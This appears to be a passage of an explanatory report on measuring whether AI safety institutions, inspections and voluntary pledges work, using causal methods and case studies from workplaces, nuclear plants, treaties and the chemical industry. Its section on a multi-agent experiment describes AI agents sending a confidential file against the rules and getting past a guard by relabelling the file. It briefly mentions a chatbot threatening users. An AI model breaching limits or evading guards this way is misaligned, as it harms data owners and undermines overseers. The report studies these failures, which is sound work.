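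One objection is that a specification could list only what the system must not do, as the law does for people. Byrnes replies that a capable system would find loopholes in any literal list, and that if it reliably followed the spirit of its rules, a long list would add little. But a long list could still help such a system, because people who sincerely want to do the right thing disagree about what it is, and detailed guidance can settle such cases in advance. One commenter on the post observed that developers already put a lot of work into specifying how their models should respond to different kinds of request.

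Another objection is that developers can learn from trial and error because AI improves gradually. Byrnes answers that no safe test resembles a world where millions of highly capable AIs are at work. He compares a model that behaves well in testing to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and then has to drive fast in cold rain.

His argument applies best to systems with open-ended tasks, and it doesn't rule out ordinary engineering around them. A commenter on the same post suggested a switch that cuts the power to a data centre and has no connection to any network. Engineers can specify such a switch fully and test it as often as they like. It would help only if somebody noticed the danger in time and was willing to cut the power, which depends more on the organisation than on the engineering.

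The table compares the conditions in the original cases with those at leading AI developers.

| Condition | Original cases | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of failure | Staff recognised that one failure could be catastrophic | Shared in part: many staff fear a catastrophe, but most failures so far have been minor |
| Skilled staff and money | Extensive training and plentiful backups | Largely shared |
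| Knowledge of the technology | Nearly complete | Lacking: developers cannot reliably predict how a new model will behave |
| Pace of change | Major changes over decades | Lacking: new models arrive every few months |
| Feedback | Fast and clear | Shared for common faults, weak for rare or hidden ones |
| Conflict with other goals | Limited, at least in peacetime | Severe: delay can cost customers and a lead over rivals |
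| A safe state to return to | Usually available, such as aborting a landing | Available before release, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public |
| Outside pressure | Regulators, superiors or the public would not accept failure | Growing, but most safety rules are still voluntary |

AI developers therefore have the resources for high reliability practices, but they lack several of the conditions that may have made those practices effective. These practices do not all depend on the same conditions. For example, a rule that any employee can halt a training run, like the sailor's right to abort a landing, does not require a deep understanding of the model, because stopping a run before release is usually safe. The rule would be less useful after release, when hospitals or power companies might depend on the model and switching it off could itself cause harm.

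Redundancy is less promising. A company might have a second AI model check the first one's work, which would help if the two made different mistakes. But models trained on similar data with similar methods may well share faults, as the two seals on Challenger did. Managers who trust the second model may also let the first one take on riskier tasks.

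## Statistical methods that separate an institution from its surroundings

Several statistical methods can supply the comparison that the Berkeley group lacked. Each estimates what would have happened without the institution, and each relies on an assumption that cannot be fully checked against the data. That assumption is easiest to defend when the institution is assigned by lottery.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

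Suppose a government drew lots to decide which companies must have a safety team. Careful companies would be no more likely to get one than careless companies, so with enough companies, those chosen and those not chosen would have had about the same incident rate if none had a team. In the earlier notation, E[Y(0) | D = 1] would equal E[Y(0) | D = 0], so the selection term would be zero and the difference in incident rates between the two groups would be the effect of the teams.

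Some regulators choose whom to inspect by lottery, although nobody assigns regulators to industries at random. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not selected. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces' injury rates fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and their injury costs fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or firms' chances of survival.

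Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, explained why simpler comparisons mislead. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. This selection makes inspections look harmful, but regression to the mean makes them look useful, because injuries tend to fall after a sudden spike whether or not an inspector comes.

Levine and his colleagues measured injuries using workers' compensation claims, because an inspection does not change the reasons for filing one. Most earlier studies used the injury logs that employers must keep, but inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order employers to fill them. In the late 1980s the federal regulator imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor records, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

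The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and classed it as non-experimental, although Levine told Congress that the team had analysed the inspections like a clinical trial. It did so because the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw and built the comparison group afterwards from uninspected firms in the same industry and region. Some of those firms may have been drawn but not visited, because inspectors had some discretion. The department therefore rated the evidence "moderate", though it was reassured that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

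A formula that Srivastava and Sah recommend for studies of AI incidents gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If one group's risk is RR times the other's, a hidden difference could explain the whole gap only if it were linked to both the institution and the outcome by a factor of at least

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A 9.4% fall means that the uninspected workplaces had about 1.10 times the risk of the inspected ones, which gives a factor of 1.44. A moderate hidden difference between the two groups would therefore be enough to explain the result. The result is believable mainly because a lottery decided which workplaces were inspected, which made such a difference unlikely. If firms had chosen for themselves whether to be inspected, a 9.4% gap would show very little.

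#### The federal lottery

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme in which they did know which workplaces had been in the draw. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, the sample contained 13,251 workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. Workplaces drawn for inspection had 3% fewer injuries involving days off work over the year of the inspection and the next three. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

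That 3% is the effect of being on the list. Inspectors never visited about a fifth of the selected workplaces, and they visited 24% of the unselected ones within the next three years, so the lottery raised the chance of an inspection by only about 56 percentage points. Dividing 3% by 0.56 suggests that an inspection reduced injuries by about 5%, although this ignores the timing of the later visits.

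The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports that each inspection led to an estimated 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The 3% figure deserves more weight because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance. Both figures, like the California study, suggest that inspections reduce injuries. But even a true lottery with about sixteen times as many workplaces as the California study left some doubt about whether the inspections worked.

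Johnson and colleagues also used the lottery to find out where inspections prevented the most injuries. They estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending the same number of inspectors to those workplaces. The average effect of an inspection therefore depends partly on how a regulator chooses which workplaces to inspect, which is part of the regulator's design.

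Both studies compared inspected and uninspected workplaces under the same regulator, so neither measured the effect of having a regulator rather than none. If fear of a visit makes every employer more careful, the comparison doesn't capture that benefit. Levine acknowledged this, and also that the California results cover only single-site firms with at least ten employees in dangerous industries.

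### Six sets of rules for the same AI agents

A researcher who studies computer programs can go further than a lottery by putting the same subjects through every institution. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes an experiment that did this with AI agents. In each episode, an agent working for an organisation called Alpha had to get a confidential file processed. It could use a specialist at Alpha or one at another organisation, Beta, but it was not allowed to send the file to Beta without approval or an authorised removal of the sensitive material. The agent chose from a fixed list of actions, and ordinary software recorded whether it broke the rule.

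X ran 96 scenarios with models from four families under six sets of rules, for 384 episodes per set. Some sets consisted only of instructions to the agent. Others included a guard, software that blocked forbidden actions and then let the agent try something else.

| Rules | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Short instruction | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
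| Detailed instruction | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed instruction plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

Both the rules and the environment affected the agents' behaviour. X made compliance less attractive by cutting the reward for keeping the file inside Alpha from 10 points to 2, while the reward for using Beta stayed at 10. Agents with no rules never sent the file improperly when the rewards were equal, but they did so in 20.8% of episodes when the gap was widest. An evaluator who saw only the episodes with equal rewards would have found no violations, even though these agents had no institution.

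The two records without violations also had different causes. Agents with the detailed instruction never tried to break the rule. Agents under the better guard tried in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped them every time. They then completed the task properly in 44 of those episodes. A less obedient model would probably break the rule under the detailed instruction but not under the better guard. Neither record proves that the risk is zero, since 384 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 1%.

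All 22 failures of the weaker guard happened in scenarios where the agent could change the file's label, for example by reformatting it, without changing the original restriction. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of them, and two of the other three models never exploited the weakness. The same guard could therefore look excellent or poor depending on which model it supervised.

The experiment has limits even as a study of AI. X built the labelling weakness on purpose, so the only discovery about it was that the agents used it. Only one agent in each episode made decisions, and the "specialists" were steps in a program. The sets of rules also differed in more than one way. The detailed instruction told agents that changing a label does not lift a restriction, but the weaker guard came with no such warning, so the results do not show that instructions work better than enforcement.

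The simulation is a poor guide to the size of any effect in a human institution, because its agents did not choose their rules, lobby against them or spend years learning how inspectors think. But it suggests asking how often people in an institution try to break the rules, and whether inspectors rely on records that the people they inspect can alter. The simulation is more direct evidence for a company choosing rules for its own AI agents, though the company would need to repeat the tests with its current models.

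### Difference-in-differences

Most institutions are not assigned to groups at random. In these cases, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that got the institution with the change over the same period in a group that did not.

Suppose incidents fall from 10 a year to 6 in a country that creates an AI regulator, and from 9 to 7 in a similar country that does not. The estimated effect of the regulator is

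(6 − 10) − (7 − 9) = −4 − (−2) = −2

Incidents fell by four a year in the regulator's country, but the second country's figures suggest that two of those would have disappeared anyway, perhaps because models everywhere became more reliable. Using only a before-and-after comparison would mean attributing all four to the regulator. Comparing the changes in the two countries also cancels out any fixed difference between them.

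The result depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the regulator, incidents in the first country would have changed by the same amount as in the second. Researchers usually check whether incidents in the two countries followed similar trends in earlier years. This helps, but it cannot show that the trends would have stayed similar.

The parallel trends assumption often fails because governments create institutions in response to bad years. Suppose the first country normally had 8 incidents a year and created its regulator after an unlucky year with 10. Even if the regulator did nothing, a return to normal would bring the count down to 8, and the fall of 2 that both countries shared would bring it to 6.

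The assumption can also hold for counts and fail for percentages, or the reverse. Suppose incidents at a large AI developer fall from 20 to 15 after it sets up a safety team, while those at a small developer without one fall from 6 to 3. In counts, incidents fell by five at the large developer and three at the small one, so the team seems to have prevented two. In percentages, incidents halved at the small developer, so we would expect the large one to fall to 10, and the team seems to have caused five extra incidents. Researchers have to decide which comparison makes sense before seeing the results, and the choice matters here because AI developers differ enormously in size.

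Chance could also explain the estimate in the first example. If incidents happen independently, its standard error is about √(10 + 6 + 9 + 7), or 5.7, so the data are compatible with any effect from 13 fewer incidents to 9 more.

#### The sale of American nuclear plants

Around 2000, after several electricity markets opened to competition, utilities sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the new owners charged market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

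Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. Her summary for a London School of Economics blog (Hausman 2014) reports falls in fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction. Safety improved even though the reactors produced more electricity after the sales, which could have exposed them to more problems.

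Hausman thinks the new owners maintained their plants better because a shutdown cost them a great deal of profit. If so, the effect depends on the surroundings. She notes that it requires a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and that an owner about to shut a plant for good might skip repairs. A country that sold its plants without such a regulator could end up with worse maintenance.

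The estimates were noisy because unsafe events are rare. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected what it described as problems with the methods and data in research on initiating events, and found a much smaller effect from the sales. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis stopped before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. A result that depends on two particular years is weak evidence that selling reactors makes them safer. This criticism applies to only one of Hausman's measures, and it does not suggest that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

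Neither study could observe the outcome that mattered most. Hausman points out that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with the smaller events. The comparison of airlines showed that this link can be hard to confirm.

### Synthetic control for a single country

Sometimes only one country has adopted an institution, and no other country closely resembles that country. Researchers can then use synthetic control, which compares the country with a weighted average of several countries that did not adopt the institution.

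Suppose country A's incident rate was 8, 7 and 6 in the three years before it created an AI safety institute. Over the same years, the rate was 10, 8 and 6 in country B and 6, 6 and 6 in country C. Neither B nor C matches A, but their average does. If the next year's rate were 6 in B and 4 in C, the average would predict a rate of 5 in A. If A's actual rate were 3, the institute's estimated effect would be −2.

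With more countries, a computer chooses the weights. They cannot be negative, they must add up to 1, and they make the mixture match the country as closely as possible before the change. If Y₁ₜ is the outcome in the country with the institute in year t, Yⱼₜ is the outcome in comparison country j, and wⱼ is that country's weight, the estimated effect in a later year is

Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

To judge whether the gap could be chance, researchers repeat the procedure for each comparison country as if it had created an institute in the same year. If the real gap is the largest of 20 gaps, the p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. With nine comparison countries, the p-value cannot fall below 0.1.

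Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller (2010) used the method to study California's 1988 tobacco-control programme. They compared California with a weighted average of states, chosen from 38 that had no similar programme. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than that average.

Synthetic control assumes that the weights that matched the country's record before the change would have continued to match it afterwards without the change. A close match over three years, as in the example above, could easily be a coincidence, so researchers want a long record. They also need comparison countries that the institution did not affect, and no other large change in the country that adopted it. If a government creates an AI safety institute and passes a strict liability law in the same year, the method can estimate only their combined effect.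 It also cannot match a country whose record was worse than all the others', because a weighted average of the others is never worse than the worst of them.

### Changes of leader

A good record may come from the person in charge rather than from the organisation's rules.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, developed a test of whether outcomes change with leaders more than chance would explain. It uses r², the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for. The test has four steps:

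1. Give each leader their own average outcome, and calculate how much of the variation these averages account for (r²).
2. Shuffle the order in which leaders served within each country, city, firm or team, keeping each leader's term in one piece and at its original length.
3. Calculate r² again with the shuffled terms.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a higher r² than the real data.

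Shuffling whole terms matters because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A leader who serves during a boom will have a good average, and a shuffled term can cover a boom too. Shuffling single years would break up these runs and make real leaders seem to matter even if they did nothing.

Without the shuffling, data on American mayors would look like strong evidence that mayors affect local employment growth. Giving each mayor a separate average accounted for 60.8% of the variation in growth, but shuffled terms accounted for 60.6% on average.

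| Leaders | Outcome | r² with real terms | Average r² with shuffled terms | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.003 |
| National leaders, democracies only | Economic growth | 0.389 | 0.391 | 0.506 |
| US state governors | Property crime | 0.182 | 0.166 | 0.038 |
| US mayors | Property crime | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.718 |
| Chief executives of large US firms | Return on assets | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.411 |
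| American football coaches (NFL) | Games won | 0.350 | 0.318 | 0.015 |

Berry and Fowler estimated that differences between national leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. The effect came from autocracies and from countries that had switched between autocracy and democracy. American governors seemed to affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not income or employment. Mayors had no detectable effect on any outcome tested.

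Chief executives had a statistically significant effect on only one of nine outcomes, the amount of cash their firms held. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 37% of the time. Sports coaches clearly mattered in all six competitions studied, accounting for 18% to 30% of the variation in results. Berry and Fowler's simulations did not cover values above 30%.

The test applied to chief executives and mayors measures whether leaders differ from each other in their results, so the findings do not mean that anyone could do these jobs. If boards always choose equally capable executives, the test will detect no difference, even though a randomly chosen person might ruin the company.

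#### Why the test fails with few leaders

Suppose an organisation has had two leaders in three years, one for two years and the other for one. There are only two possible orders, so the p-value from shuffling them has only two possible values, neither of them convincing. If both leaders had served for two years, swapping them would change nothing. An AI safety institute with three past heads who served for different lengths of time would have six possible orders, so even if the real order fitted best, one shuffle in six would match it by chance.

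The test can also find a leader effect where none exists if bad results lead to a leader's removal. Berry and Fowler checked this with simulations in which leaders had no effect but lost their jobs after bad results as often as real leaders do. The test gave false alarms between 3% and 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The problem could be worse for AI safety teams, whose heads may resign or lose their jobs over a single accident or dispute.

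Berry and Fowler also assumed that leaders affect results only while in office. The head of a safety team might spend two years building a testing laboratory that prevents accidents only after a successor takes over, and the successor would get the credit.

Judging one person is harder still. Adam Walsh's 1945 season was the best first season of any NFL coach, relative to the strength of his opponents. In 62% of simulations where all coaches were equally good, at least one matched his record. Berry and Fowler could not distinguish any coach from a lucky average one until he had completed five seasons. A government may have to decide whether to keep the new head of its AI institute well before it has comparable evidence.

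### Staff who move between offices

Staff who change employers offer another way to separate the effects of people from those of organisations. Suppose Ana's safety office scores 8 out of 10 for the quality of its reviews, and Ben's scores 5. The 3-point difference could come from the people or the offices. Ana then replaces Ben at the second office, and its score rises to 7. Ana scored 1 point higher at the first office than at the second, so the first office accounts for 1 point of the difference. At the second office she scored 2 points higher than Ben, so she accounts for the other 2.

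With many people and offices, researchers estimate all the effects together:

outcome = effect of the person + effect of the organisation + other measured factors + chance

Methods that use staff moves to separate an organisation's effect from that of its people can compare two organisations only if moves connect them, either directly or through other organisations. The comparison also requires that people do not move because their performance is about to change, and that a person adds the same amount wherever they work. The second assumption would fail if someone were good only because they worked well with a particular manager. When few people move, chance errors in the estimates can make people and organisations seem to differ more than they do.

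Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, applied this approach to 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. Price is a convenient measure because a good buyer should pay less than a bad one for the same item. Individual officials and their organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices paid for narrowly defined items.

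They also studied a rule that favoured domestic suppliers. It improved results substantially, but only where the officials in charge were ineffective. Its effect therefore varied with its setting, much like the effect of central bank independence.

### What the methods would need in AI

AI safety institutions currently offer little of what these methods require.

| Method | What AI would have to supply | Main obstacle |
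|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Hundreds or thousands of organisations with a known chance of selection | There are only a few leading developers |
| Difference-in-differences | Comparable incident rates from before and after a rule, for groups with and without it | Few such records exist, and one rule may affect both groups |
| Synthetic control | Long records from one country with an institution and many without | Most AI safety institutes are only a few years old |
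| Leader test | Many leaders with terms of different lengths | Most institutions have had few leaders |
| Staff moves | Many people who do measurable work at several organisations | Safety staff work in teams, and few of their tasks produce a score |

The number of incidents matters as much as the number of organisations. Suppose researchers compare two equally large groups, and incidents happen independently. They need about 50 incidents in the group without the institution to have an 80% chance of detecting that it halves the incident rate. They need about 1,500 to detect a 10% reduction, which is roughly what the California inspections achieved. Srivastava and Sah propose a study to test whether highly automated AI systems are at least three times as likely to cause harm. They want data on more than 500 incidents and on how many systems were in use.

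Outcomes must also be measured the same way in each group. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that AI companies choose what to disclose. Their example is Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. If a new rule forces companies in one country to disclose such failures, incidents will appear to rise only there, and a difference-in-differences estimate will wrongly show that the rule caused more incidents.

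#### AI laws as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that happens to expose similar organisations to different conditions. Srivastava and Sah suggest looking for them in AI law, because jurisdictions introduce rules at different times.

Several AI rules already have start dates that these methods can use. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to have an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law on frontier AI developers took effect in January 2026. The EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI are due to start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

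Staggered adoption dates are useful because a coincidence is less likely to explain several changes than one. If three places adopt a rule in different years and incidents fall soon after each adoption, a single improvement in technology is a poor explanation. But comparing later adopters with earlier ones can mislead. If a rule's effect grows over time, incidents will still be falling among the early adopters, which makes the rule look less effective in the later ones.

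Researchers could also use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a rule's threshold with cases just below it, on the assumption that they differ only in whether the rule applies. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶. The method works best when many cases lie close to the threshold and nobody can control which side a case falls on. Few models lie close to either threshold, and a developer can plan a training run to stay below it.

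#### When every rule reaches the same companies

Leading developers sell their models around the world, so a rule in one place can change their behaviour everywhere. Suppose California requires better testing, and its incident rate falls from 10 to 5 as a result. If developers release the same safer models in Texas, the rate there also falls from 10 to 5. Difference-in-differences compares the change in one state with the change in the other, so it would give an effect of zero even though the rule halved incidents in both states.

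Spillovers can also make a rule look better than it is. If developers respond to a European rule by testing risky products outside Europe first, incidents might fall by two in Europe and rise by two elsewhere. Subtracting the change elsewhere from the change in Europe would give an estimated effect of −4, although the total number of incidents had not changed. Counting incidents in both places would reveal the problem, but it would leave the researcher without a comparison group.

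These methods are therefore more promising for organisations that use AI than for those that develop the most powerful models. Thousands of hospitals, banks and employers use AI systems, and a rule about how a hospital must supervise its system may have little effect on hospitals in other countries. A regulator that could not audit every organisation that uses AI could choose among them by lottery, as the workplace inspectors did, and keep a list of all those entered. The results would show whether auditing these organisations reduces harm, but not whether a safety team at a leading developer prevents a catastrophe.

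A large AI developer could randomly assign extra monitoring to half of the projects in which its staff use AI agents. Closer monitoring will find more problems, so the developer would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the monitoring, like the compensation claims in the California study. Records from a security team that checks all the projects equally might provide this measure.

Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce better evidence about risks. The order in which duties begin affects the quality of that evidence. If companies have to report incidents and usage for two years before a safety rule takes effect, researchers will have a baseline. If both duties begin on the same day, nobody will be able to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the reporting. Europe's high-risk duties are more than a year away, so hospitals,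 banks and employers have time to start keeping those records.

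## Whether voluntary safety commitments change companies or attract careful ones

Most safety rules for the leading AI developers are voluntary. A company that already tests its models carefully can sign a pledge while changing almost nothing it does, and people may credit the pledge for the company's good record. A company with a poor record may also sign, to reassure customers and discourage governments from passing laws. Existing differences between companies that sign and those that don't can therefore make pledges look more or less effective than they are.

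A company can keep a safety commitment without changing its behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that compliance with treaties is often high because states agree to do little more than they would have done anyway. Similarly, a pledge to do safety research changes nothing at a company that already does such research and plans to continue.

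### Treaties that constrain and treaties that screen

Political scientists have debated a similar question about Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts Article VIII promises, among other things, to let residents buy foreign currency to pay for imports and other current transactions. The IMF does not directly reward governments for accepting it or punish them for refusing. Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that acceptance still constrains governments, because breaking a public legal promise would damage their reputation with investors.

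*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) used Simmons's data to examine up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted these payments in 26% of their yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76%. Simmons had estimated that, after allowing for economic conditions, signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

Von Stein thought this was still too high, because the Fund usually encouraged governments to lift their restrictions before urging them to sign. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing. Once she allowed for economic conditions, she could not distinguish these countries' behaviour in those years from that of existing signatories.

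Some reasons for signing, such as a sincere belief in open markets, do not appear in any dataset. Von Stein's model represents them with two unmeasured terms, u and e:

propensity to sign = effect of measured conditions + u

propensity to restrict = effect of measured conditions + e

If the unmeasured factors that lead governments to sign also tend to make them less likely to restrict payments, signatories will restrict payments less often even if the treaty does nothing. Von Stein estimated the equation for restrictions separately for signatories and non-signatories, and let the unmeasured influences on signing and on restrictions be correlated in each group. The correlation was −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the second was not statistically significant. With this correction, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a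 country had lifted them, and had almost no effect after that.

She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens governments. Becoming a signatory takes enough effort to deter governments that don't intend to comply, so a signature gives investors accurate information about a government but does little to change its behaviour. A safety pledge that only careful AI companies could sign might inform customers in the same way. But a government that persuaded a careless company to sign would gain little.

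#### The reply from Simmons and Hopkins

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. The governments that sign are those that expect to comply, and signing gives them an extra reason to comply when something unexpected tempts them not to. Some may also have lifted their restrictions in order to sign, in which case the improvement before signing is partly an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. Countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards, which fits an entry requirement better than a lasting concern for reputation.

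Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. She had included a variable marking the years after a country signed, to keep those years from influencing her estimates of why countries sign. Every observation it marked was a signatory, and this type of model has no valid solution when a variable predicts the result so completely. Her model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999.

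To estimate how much of the gap between 27 and 13 points came from selection, they reran von Stein's model with both correlations set to zero. This removes the correction for unmeasured reasons but keeps her other changes to Simmons's method. For countries one year past their last restriction, the estimated effect of signing rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the gap therefore came from other modelling choices, such as how each model accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

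For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. They divided the data into six-year periods and found 66 in which a country signed in the fifth year. They could match between 42 and 47 of these to periods without a signature, depending on how they filled in missing data. On average, the two groups had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. They were also similar on many other measures, including openness to foreign capital and membership of the main world trade agreement, which served as rough measures of political will. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than the matched countries (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

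This interval is wide enough to include von Stein's 13 points. In one of the matched samples, 66% of both groups still had restrictions in the year before the signatories signed. Since the Fund generally did not let countries sign while they had restrictions, many of these signatories must have lifted theirs in the year of signing. The treaty deserves credit if they did so in order to sign, but not if a new finance minister had already decided to lift them and signed as a formality. Comparing the countries' earlier records cannot distinguish these cases, but memos and minutes from the finance ministry might.

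### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A company could keep a safety pledge without making anyone safer, so studies that measure harm are more useful than those that measure compliance. The best-studied voluntary safety programme is Responsible Care. The American chemical industry's main trade association launched it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and the industry's reputation collapsed.

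King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the programme required every member of the association to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no pollution targets, so firms chose their own. Firms also assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

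Such a programme could still work. Executives might be ashamed to report poor results to their peers, and firms could learn from each other at the association's workshops. But if good and bad firms all display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell which ones deserve pressure, and the bad ones have less reason to improve.

To find out which effect was stronger, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government each year. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Von Stein found the opposite pattern for Article VIII, where the countries that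 signed were those that already behaved well.

King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up improvement. In one analysis, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. In another, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, membership had no significant effect. The second analysis handles selection better, but it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

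#### Pollution and accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to address selection in a sample of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their instruments were influences on a firm's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, if local officials in New Jersey pressure a Dow plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and all its plants then become members, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. If the Louisiana plant becomes cleaner than similar plants owned by non-members, membership is a plausible cause.

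They found that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so this difference equals nearly four years of average progress. However, an earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most analyses and an increase of 7–9% in a few. The evidence that members did not improve faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that membership made them worse. The method would also fail if a firm that learned to cut pollution in New Jersey used the same technique in Louisiana.

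The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. Using matching instead, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This is a fall of about 15% from the rate without the programme implied by the first estimate (about 4.3 per 100 plants).

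The larger figure relies on Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution made firms more likely to join but did not directly affect accidents. This is questionable, since replacing old equipment to satisfy pollution inspectors may also make an explosion less likely. The matching estimate avoids this assumption but doesn't account for unmeasured differences between firms. The programme probably reduced accidents, but perhaps by much less than two-thirds.

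Both sets of results could be correct, because firms' reasons for preventing accidents differ from their reasons for preventing pollution. An explosion can kill a firm's own staff and destroy its plant, so managers may be glad to adopt a better safety procedure once they hear of it. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, so a firm gains little by paying to reduce them unless it faces sanctions. Accidents are also harder to hide than emissions. In slides on the accident study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran define a reportable accident as one that causes at least one death or three hospitalisations.

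An evaluator of Responsible Care would have recommended it to other industries after looking only at accidents, but warned against it after looking only at pollution. This suggests checking AI companies separately for failures that hurt the company, such as a chatbot that embarrasses it in public, and failures that mostly harm others, such as help with fraud, since a pledge could reduce the first kind without affecting the second.

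A voluntary programme can also be stricter than Responsible Care was. King and Lenox contrast it with the American nuclear industry's safety association, which twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care later became stricter, making independent certification mandatory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The results above therefore apply to the programme's weaker form, which most closely resembles the early pledges by AI companies.

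### Scoring companies on the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report on capabilities and risks.

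*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

Companies that signed the commitments earlier tended to score higher. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

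These scores help hold companies to their word, but they do not show what signing achieved. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and only after they signed. Their search for evidence also went back to the start of 2023, so a company could get credit for something it did months before it made any commitment. For Apple, the search covered about a year and a half before it signed and only five months afterwards.

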